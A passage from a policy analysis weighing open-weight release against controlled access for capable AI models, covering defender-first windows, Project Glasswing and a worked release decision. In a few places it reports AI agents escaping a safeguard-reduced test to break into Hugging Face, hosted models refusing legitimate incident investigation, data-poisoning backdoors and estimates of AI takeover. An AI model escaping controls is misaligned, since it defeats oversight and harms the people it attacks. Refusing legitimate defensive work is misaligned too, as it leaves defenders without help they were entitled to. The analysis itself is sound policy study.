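These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he widened the ranges, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%, almost level with the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights.

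The results are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases when attackers found substitutes most slowly and 12.9% when they found them fastest. It was best in 2.5% of cases at the lowest level of opportunistic misuse and 38.2% at the highest. The argument that serious attackers will get the capability anyway therefore leaves out what may be the larger consideration, the number of less serious attackers a release would enable.

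### The assumptions and the missing measurements

Commey chose his baseline values for illustration and did not estimate them from data. He lists six things that nobody has measured:

- How long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute.
- How long defenders need, and what it costs them.
- How long defenders take to turn access into working protection.
- How many opportunists a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
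- How much extra defensive work wider access produces, and how the cost of protection compares with the cost of attack.
- How often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, and how long it takes to get an exception.

The best available measurement of attackers' wait is the lag of open models in hacking, which AISI put at four to seven months. This is the time until a comparable model appears, but a particular attacker might get one sooner by theft or need longer to put it to use. If the average wait were four to seven months, the attackers' rate would be between about 1.7 and 3 a year, two or three times Commey's baseline.

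Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find their substitutes independently, which seems the least realistic part of the model. When Z.ai posted GLM-5.2, both groups got the same substitute on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, the two groups should find them at similar rates, and withholding a model would give neither group much advantage over the other. Any difference in their rates would come mainly from theft and covert distillation, which are open to criminals and states but not to law-abiding defenders.

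The formula treats a substitute as either adequate or not, but real substitutes can be adequate for only some purposes. Kimi K3, for example, got through a simulated company network but never took full control of the Chrome component. Anyone using the formula therefore has to say which capability it refers to, since the rate for finding flaws may be much higher than the rate for building reliable attacks.

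Finally, Commey's baseline case has everyone able to use open weights as soon as they are released, which isn't true of very large models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for K3, and a well-funded criminal group may be able to rent these more easily than a volunteer who maintains a software library. Commey tested the effect of such differences by delaying each group's effective use of the weights. Immediate release with safeguards did better than a defender-first window only if defenders put the weights to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

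### When a defender-first window helps

A defender-first window is meant to give selected defenders a model before attackers get it, so that they can use it to find and fix flaws before others can use it to exploit them. Early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

Commey gives defenders a deployment rate, μ, so that protection takes 1/μ years on average. The chance that they finish at about time *t* is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end at τ gives:

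chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction μ ÷ (μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The remaining term is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose that deployment takes three months on average, so μ is 4, and that attackers have Commey's baseline rate of 0.95. With no time limit, defenders would win 4 ÷ 4.95, or 81%, of the time. They would win 57% of the time with a three-month window and 74% with a six-month window. The table compares these results with those for defenders who need a year on average.

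| Length of window | Deployment takes 3 months on average | Deployment takes 1 year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 20% |
| 6 months | 74% | 32% |
| 12 months | 80% | 44% |
| No limit | 81% | 51% |

Defenders gain far more from deploying faster than from having a longer window. Quick defenders do better with a three-month window than slow ones could with a window of any length, because a longer window also gives attackers more time to find a substitute for the withheld model. Commey therefore suggests tying public release to milestones, such as tested patches, as well as to a date.

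The formula may be too pessimistic about the early months. It assumes that attackers have the same chance of finding a substitute in the first week as in any later one, although a rival usually needs several months to build a comparable model. Suppose that attackers wait five months on average, defenders need three months on average, and the window lasts six. Under the formula, defenders have a 60% chance of success. If the substitute instead arrived exactly five months after the start, their chance would be 81%. However, someone could steal the weights in the first week, no matter how long rivals take to build a comparable model.

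### The comparison with disclosing software flaws

The software industry has long faced a similar problem with newly reported flaws. The vendor needs time to write a patch, but the longer researchers wait to disclose a flaw, the more likely an attacker is to find it too. In 2008 Arora, Telang and Xu worked out the best time to disclose. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises their answer as a deadline long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make the vendor hurry. The usual deadline is now 90 days, sometimes with a 30-day extension. If the vendor releases a patch sooner, researchers commonly wait about 45 days after its release before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it.

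A defender-first window resembles a vulnerability disclosure deadline, except that the developer of the AI model sets it and the risk is that attackers will find a substitute model rather than the flaw. A vendor with a 90-day deadline has one known flaw to fix, while defenders with a new model first have to find the flaws, possibly thousands of them, many in other people's software. Volunteers maintain some of that software, and a deadline puts little useful pressure on those who already have more reports than they can read.

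Landolt and colleagues built their own model of such a window. In weekly rounds, defenders find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build an attack, though they can also work backwards from a shipped patch. For a single flaw, the success rates that Landolt and colleagues used imply these average times:

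| Who has which model | Attackers have a working attack | Defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only defenders have Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both work faster, but attackers still finish first and their lead doubles. Defenders finish first only when they alone have the new model. Their lead is then about ten days, but users still need weeks to install the patch. In the full calculation, the best window before public release for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 compared with immediate release.

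The figure of 168 days deserves little weight. Landolt and colleagues got their success rates by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and interpret benchmark results. With one flaw instead of two, the best window in most of their trials was around 12 weeks. They also chose a penalty for delay from the range in which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. Attackers in their model cannot find a substitute during the window, whereas Commey's formula includes that risk. The ordering in the table is more believable than the length of the window, because the ordering follows from defenders having more steps to complete.

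### Early access to Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, was an attempt at a defender-first window. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations would join the first 50 or so. The new organisations were in over 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so the window covered a small fraction of them. The partners' access matters more than their number suggests, because many of them maintain software that other organisations use.

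Some partners deployed fixes quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A company like Mozilla can finish every step itself because it has its own engineers, controls its own code and can send updates to its users.

Maintainers of open-source software were much slower to patch flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but most of the 530 had no patch yet, so that average presumably covers only flaws that were patched quickly. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. Anthropic pointed out that most of the usual 90-day period remained and said it expected many more patches soon.

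Few patches arrived. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a security company's analysis of Anthropic's public records, counted 37,966 findings by 9 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, which suggests that part of the delay came from filtering out reports that needed no fix.

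*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project, which can't be right, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws. Anthropic's records evidently leave out much of what partners repaired in their own software, and Anthropic says it also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. The count is still strong evidence that finding flaws early did not lead to prompt repair in open-source projects.

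In Commey's terms, deployment was fast for some defenders and very slow for others, so a single average would describe neither group. The end of the window is also hard to date. On 2 June Anthropic said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to release such capabilities generally. By 12 June it was selling Fable 5, a version of its next model with safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted. Attackers who could not get past Fable 5's safeguards were still waiting for a substitute.

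Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June. GLM-5.3, a substitute for at least one task, came sooner. Its weights were public by mid-September, about five months after Glasswing began, and researchers later used the model to turn Firefox patches into working attacks. Mozilla's 271 fixes came well before then, but most of the flaws in Anthropic's open-source records were apparently still unfixed, and so remained exposed to anyone who could find them with GLM-5.3.

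Nobody can say how many attacks the window prevented. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. The early fixes may have worked, or attackers may have had little interest in these flaws. It is also unclear how much of the repair work needed a restricted model. Business customers used Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. They were quicker than the open-source maintainers because they did not have to report the flaws to anyone else.

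### Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion

Glasswing gave selected defenders more access than the public had. But in July 2026, safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

Hugging Face wanted to reconstruct what the intruding agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this meant sending models large numbers of real attack commands, which set off the models' safeguards. The disclosure does not name the models, but CBS News and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identify them as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

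OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in which the company had reduced their safeguards. They were using a model that the public could not get, while Hugging Face, which they attacked, had the restricted public versions. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun its investigation with open models when the two companies made contact. Open weights therefore helped the defender in this case, not the attacker.

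People drew different lessons from this. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks as saying that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, argued that open source was the fastest way to give all defenders what attackers already had. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure. It said that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a tested model ready on their own machines before an attack.

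The cautious reading fits the facts better because Hugging Face needed a model that could read a log, and GLM-5.2 was good enough for that. The incident provides little evidence about withholding a model like Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at building attacks. Sacks's argument is reasonable for log analysis, where refusing the request kept nothing from attackers, but it does not extend to tasks that no open model can yet do.

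Hugging Face was also an unusually well-prepared defender. GLM-5.2 had been available for about a month, and the company had the hardware and staff to run it, so it could switch to a substitute almost immediately. A hospital in the same position might have had neither the hardware nor the staff. For such an organisation, downloadable weights may be less useful than a provider that can quickly lift restrictions for a verified investigator. Commey suggests either this arrangement or a vetted private copy of a model as a way to help defenders without necessarily publishing the weights.

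The incident is direct evidence on one of the six measurements Commey lists as missing, the chance that safeguards block legitimate defensive work, but a single case can't establish how often this happens. Nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse investigators or how long it takes to get an exception. Nobody ran the same log through a hosted model with its restrictions lifted either, so it isn't known whether GLM-5.2 did the job better or worse than the models that refused would have.

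## Choosing what to release

Developers have to decide how to release their models without most of the measurements that Commey lists as missing, so they rely on rules of thumb and general arguments for and against openness. A sound argument about hacking may not apply to virology, or one for withholding weights to withholding a paper.

### The argument for withholding weights

People who want a developer to keep a model's weights private usually rely on four claims:

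1. Publishing the weights gives the capability to anyone, permanently.
2. Some of those people would use it to do grave harm and have no adequate substitute.
3. The expected harm is greater than the benefits lost by withholding.
4. Withholding delays those people for long enough to matter.

All four have to be true of the same model. "Anyone" is open to dispute because few people can run the largest models, and "permanently" is because newer models soon overtake them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that a developer who regrets a release can still slow the model's spread by taking down the download and make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

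Releasing a safer version gets ordinary users to switch, but malicious users have no reason to, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* points out. Hosting companies will run a large model for people who lack the hardware. Whether a model becomes obsolete depends on its use. An old hacking model becomes less useful as companies patch the flaws it can find, but good advice on growing a virus will still be good in ten years.

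A common objection to the claim about grave harm is that very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers. A reader raised it in response to Greenblatt (2025), *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay by an AI safety researcher. The reader recalled that Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for imaginary terrorist plots, which produced many cheap ways to do great damage that real terrorists have not tried. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are rare. But he thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify concern, and that one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings have.

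*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that even rival states share an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists, and should therefore guard the weights of the most advanced models. The argument is strongest for groups that couldn't build or steal a comparable model.

Criminals have a clear motive for hacking because they can make money from it. But *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. This could mean that criminals have little need for open weights. It could also reflect who documents misuse, since misuse of downloaded models is much harder to see.

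### Greenblatt's estimate of harm and benefit

Greenblatt wrote his essay soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Greenblatt asked whether it would be bad if anyone could download a model with that ability.

He estimated the cost at about 100,000 deaths a year on average, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had the ability. In most years there would be no attack at all. The average comes mainly from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He put that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year:

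0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

The estimate would reach 100,000 deaths a year only if the added chance were about 0.33% or some of the pandemics were much deadlier than Covid-19. Greenblatt calls his estimate quite uncertain, and one reader thought 0.1% was too low. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he puts the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large.

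Greenblatt still thinks that publishing such models probably does more good than harm, because he is much more worried about later AI systems. He thinks there is a roughly 30% chance that AI takes control from humans, and he expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, or 1.6 billion of the world's 8 billion. Open weights might reduce this danger by letting researchers outside the companies study and alter capable models, and by showing the public what AI can do. A year of open weights would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced the later toll by one part in 16,000, or 100,000 deaths.

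No study could detect an effect that small, and the effect might be in the other direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights can also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. His conclusion therefore depends on which effect he judges to be larger.

One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, publishing only small models could provide most of the research benefit. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use a 70-billion-parameter model and would probably move to somewhat larger ones, but agreed that the benefit was uncertain.

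Greenblatt's view changes for more capable models. He thinks open weights will probably be harmful once models can make AI research substantially faster, perhaps by half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less certain about models that can speed up the development of new biological weapons, but expects releasing their weights to be harmful too.

Whether a model is safe enough to release also depends on the defences in place. Greenblatt thinks that thorough screening of DNA orders and customers could remove most of the risk from a model like the one he describes, though not from one that can help design new weapons. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third. Weights that are too dangerous to publish today could therefore become acceptable once governments make DNA screening compulsory.

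He does not campaign for release, which he says would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also advises people mainly worried about AI takeover not to campaign against release.

### How long withholding lasts

Even if a release would do more harm than good, withholding it achieves little if another developer soon publishes an equivalent. In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of its 2024 review, NTIA warned that the risks would persist despite any US restrictions unless other capable countries imposed similar ones. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. An American company that withholds its weights may therefore lose users to a Chinese competitor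 while barely delaying attackers.

Even a few months can be valuable in hacking. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. That is long enough for a well-staffed company like Mozilla to find and fix hundreds of security flaws.

Delaying a release by a few months helps much less in biology. Anthropic worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. A six-month delay would therefore provide little beyond six months of safety, unless governments use the time to improve DNA screening.

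Several developers, including Chinese ones, would have to withhold such models to protect people from biological attacks for longer. At least one Chinese developer, Z.ai, has accepted the principle. It helped write the framework in which Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses a "red line", and one set of these lines covers biological threats. Nobody yet knows whether Z.ai would suspend a release that its competitors were about to match.

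### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The best-known recent argument for openness is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that many other companies signed. It came out a week after Kimi K3, when policymakers in Washington were discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI (Shepard, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, 2026).

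The letter had 25 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number at 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Anthropic still had not signed.

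The companies ask the government not to prohibit open weights or restrict them prematurely. They don't promise to publish their own weights, so OpenAI could sign and still keep its best models closed. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they don't name any capability that would be too dangerous to publish.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

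Amodei does not say what should happen when an open model fails the test. The developer of a closed model could strengthen its filters and try again, but users can remove any filters from an open model, so its developer might have to keep the weights private. His proposal could therefore stop some open releases, although he is right that it doesn't ban them all.

Both sides have money at stake. Chipmakers and hosting companies do more business when good models are free, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. The accusation is a reason to check Anthropic's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

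### The argument for openness

The letter's main arguments for open weights are that they strengthen defence, allow outside scrutiny, prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, and let customers keep control of their data.

The companies say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers, particularly in biology. Hugging Face's investigation supports the letter, since an open model did the work when closed ones refused. Project Glasswing supports a more cautious view, because a better model found flaws faster than many open-source maintainers could deal with them. Open weights help defence most when defenders can act on a model's answers straight away. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the open-model developer Thinking Machines, says that a responsible release also involves supporting defenders.

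Researchers who have the weights can check the company's claims and study a model's internal workings, which they can't do through an ordinary API. The letter compares this with open-source software, where outsiders find and fix mistakes. The comparison is limited because programmers can read source code, but nobody fully understands the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. The Manhattan Institute cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and doubts that anyone can verify that a downloaded model has none. Fixes are also harder to distribute because people who have copies may never install them.

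*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggests giving selected researchers and auditors special access instead. But the company might then choose its own critics and could cut them off. An independent body could choose them if it had enough authority to make companies cooperate.

Events that month gave some support to the letter's argument about concentration of power. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, said that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest closed models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve private companies' releases. People who already have a model's weights can keep using it whatever a company or government decides, but they still depend on a few rich developers for the next model.

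The hardest claim for supporters of withholding to answer is that a safety test can show that a model is dangerous, but not that its developer should be trusted with sole control of it.

Open weights also protect privacy, which matters to a hospital that does not want patient records to leave its computers. The same privacy hides misuse from everyone who might stop it. However, most organisations that need privacy don't need the most dangerous capabilities. A hospital can summarise records with a model that is useless for attacking browsers. The letter makes a similar point about cost, recommending "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised models elsewhere. Much of its case therefore supports good open models in general and does not require publishing the weights of the most capable ones.

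### What governments have decided

In its 2024 review, NTIA considered whether the US government should restrict, monitor or promote open weights. It recommended that the government monitor them by collecting evidence about risks and preparing to act if those risks became serious. NTIA noted that restrictions could slow safety research and drive developers abroad. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. A rule for large models would also miss some existing harms, since people were making sexual images of children with models far smaller than those NTIA was reviewing.

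Because nobody can recall published weights, monitoring works best if officials test a model before its release, as they did with Kimi K3.

The US government still does not restrict the publication of weights. An order that President Trump signed in June lets it access certain models up to 30 days before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government's voluntary pre-release reviews cover only closed American models that are among the most advanced at hacking, although officials might include open-weight models if their capabilities jump. As reported, the reviews would also miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at virology.

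By 18 November, officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They had not restricted or punished the Chinese developers. Disclosure might discourage a company like Airbnb, which uses a Chinese model for customer service, but it would not affect criminals' use of these models.

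The UK AI Security Institute has published guidance but no binding rules. In August 2025 it judged data filtering and full-access audits particularly important for open models. In these audits, testers can alter the weights as an attacker would. The institute also recommends staged release and customer checks, and suggests keeping the weights of high-risk models private. But it doesn't say how dangerous a model has to be to count as high-risk, so developers must still decide that themselves.

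### Five decision rules

| Rule | What the developer does | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability threshold | Withholds the weights of any model above a set level | A test of the model after fine-tuning, linked to real harm | Ignores substitutes, and the company can move the threshold |
| Marginal risk | Publishes if the model adds little to what people already have | A fair comparison with existing models and tools | Small additions can accumulate |
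| Staged release | Widens access in steps and stops if problems appear | Signs of misuse that show up before the next step | Publishing the weights is still irreversible |
| Managed access | Gives sensitive capabilities only to vetted users | Reliable checks on users and their activity | Excludes some defenders and gives the provider more power |
| Release after a set delay | Publishes the weights on a fixed date | How quickly defenders act and attackers find substitutes | The date can arrive before the defences |

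A fixed threshold is the easiest rule to announce in advance and for outsiders to check. A threshold that moves with society's defences, as Tse and colleagues recommend, is more realistic than a permanent limit. But under a moving threshold, a company that wants to publish can argue that defences have improved.

Staged release produces useful evidence if the first stage is a hosted preview. The developer can see what people try to do and how often the safeguards fail, but not what people would do with the safeguards removed, so a trouble-free preview provides little evidence about the risks of publishing the weights. A developer that has already promised a date for the weights may also find it hard to withhold them.

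The Manhattan Institute proposes a version of the set delay. American laboratories would get an exemption from antitrust law to cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. A schedule would help businesses plan, but if a model failed its evaluation shortly before the date, the laboratory would have to either miss the date or publish the model anyway. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models may be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe to publish.

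Each of these rules also needs a default for cases where the evidence is unclear. Tests can rarely detect a small increase in risk, so requiring proof of harm will permit almost every release, and requiring proof of safety will permit almost none. Özcan and colleagues put the burden on the developer, who would have to assess the risks rigorously before opening a model. This seems reasonable for weights, because a developer can publish them later but can't take them back. Waiting also does permanent harm, such as attacks that defenders could have stopped with the model, so the default should not last indefinitely.

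### A worked decision

Suppose a company has trained a model that is strong at both hacking and virology. The company switches off the safeguards, fine-tunes the model as an attacker might, and gets these invented results:

| Test | New model | Best downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks built from 20 recent browser flaws | 12 | 1 |
| Mistakes found in unpublished virology procedures | 61% | 55% |

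Expert virologists find 45% of the mistakes. Which skill is the problem depends on the rule used. Under a marginal-risk rule it is hacking, because downloadable models can already do nearly as much in virology. A fixed threshold at the level of human experts would stop the release because of virology, even though an existing open model already exceeds it. A six-month delay would give defenders time to fix many browser flaws but would do little about biological viruses.

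The company can apply different filters to the two skills when it runs the model on its own servers, but not when it releases the weights for download, because the weights contain both.

| Item | Decision for now | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withhold, and review every three months | Progress on both skills, by the conditions below |
| Hosted access | Offer to the public with filters, and without them to vetted users | Testers get past the filters, or the filters often block defenders |
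| Methods paper | Publish the safety work but not the new training method | Other laboratories publish the method or clearly have it |
| Code | Publish the flaw-finding program but not the attack-building one | Similar attack-building tools become public |
| Data | Publish ordinary programming data only | For hacking exercises, patches for the flaws they contain |
| Evaluation results | Publish scores and test conditions, but not hazardous details | Patches become available, or outsiders can't check the claims |
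| Announcement | Announce after the first defenders have access | A leak, or a serious flaw with no available fix |

Publishing the weights now would let any criminal with suitable hardware build attacks that no downloadable model can manage. The company should reconsider the hacking risk when an open model can build about as many attacks as this one, or when the main browser makers have used the model and distributed their fixes. Virology needs a separate condition, such as compulsory DNA screening, or a version of the model that was trained without the hazardous material and stays weak at virology after specialists try to restore the skill. A rival's equally good virology model would be a reason to reconsider, but not enough by itself to justify release, because small additions to the risk can accumulate.

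In the meantime, the company could publish a smaller model trained on filtered data, if it passes the same tests. This would give researchers and privacy-conscious customers much of what they need. Because the company may later have commercial reasons to change its conditions for releasing the large model, it should write them down now and let an outside reviewer judge whether they have been met.

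**Hosted access.** Most customers want help with ordinary work, so the company can sell access widely and still block help with building cyberattacks and with the most hazardous virology. Security teams can apply for fewer restrictions. An organisation under attack should get an answer within hours, so that it doesn't end up in Hugging Face's position. When virologists apply, the company should consider the project and the institution as well as the person. It should apply equally strict filters to older models with similar skills, because people who are refused will try those next.

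A methods paper could cut short the delay that the company is trying to create. If most of the improvement in hacking came from a new way of training models to stay on track during long tasks, a well-funded laboratory could apply that idea to its own model and publish the weights. Greenblatt, who is fairly tolerant of open weights, also opposes releases that reveal important advances unknown to the other leading developers. The company can still publish its safeguard designs and their failures, which would help other developers more than attackers if the company fixes the failures first.

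**Code.** Publishing the program that searches for flaws would add little, because AISLE has already published one. Publishing the program that turns a flaw into a working attack could immediately make every existing open model more dangerous. Before deciding, the company should measure this effect by connecting the attack program to the best downloadable model and repeating the browser test. If the score stays near 1 out of 20, publishing the attack program would do little harm. If it rises to 6, the program provides a large part of the capability, and withholding the weights alone would protect much less than the company thought.

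**Data.** The company can share the hacking exercises with vetted security researchers. It should keep the virology examples private even if it later releases the weights, because someone would need those examples to restore the skill to a filtered model. The computing for that retraining costs very little, so the missing data may be the main obstacle. Ordinary programming data doesn't pose this risk, but the company should check it for personal information and copyright problems.

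**Evaluation results.** Outsiders can't judge a decision to withhold a model without knowing how the company tested it. The company should publish the scores with and without safeguards, the number of attempts, the cost and the false alarm rate. It should keep private the unpatched flaws and any breakdown of the virology score that shows which laboratory steps the model helps with most. Government evaluators can see the full results and say publicly whether they agree.

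**Announcement.** The company can't keep a commercial model's abilities secret for long, and organisations outside the access programme need to know that they should install updates quickly. Rivals can also learn from an announcement what is possible, so the company should not say what caused the improvement or name a particular virus. It should wait to announce the model until the first defenders have it and have started working on fixes. If the model has found a serious, unfixed flaw in widely used software, the company can announce the model without mentioning the flaw.
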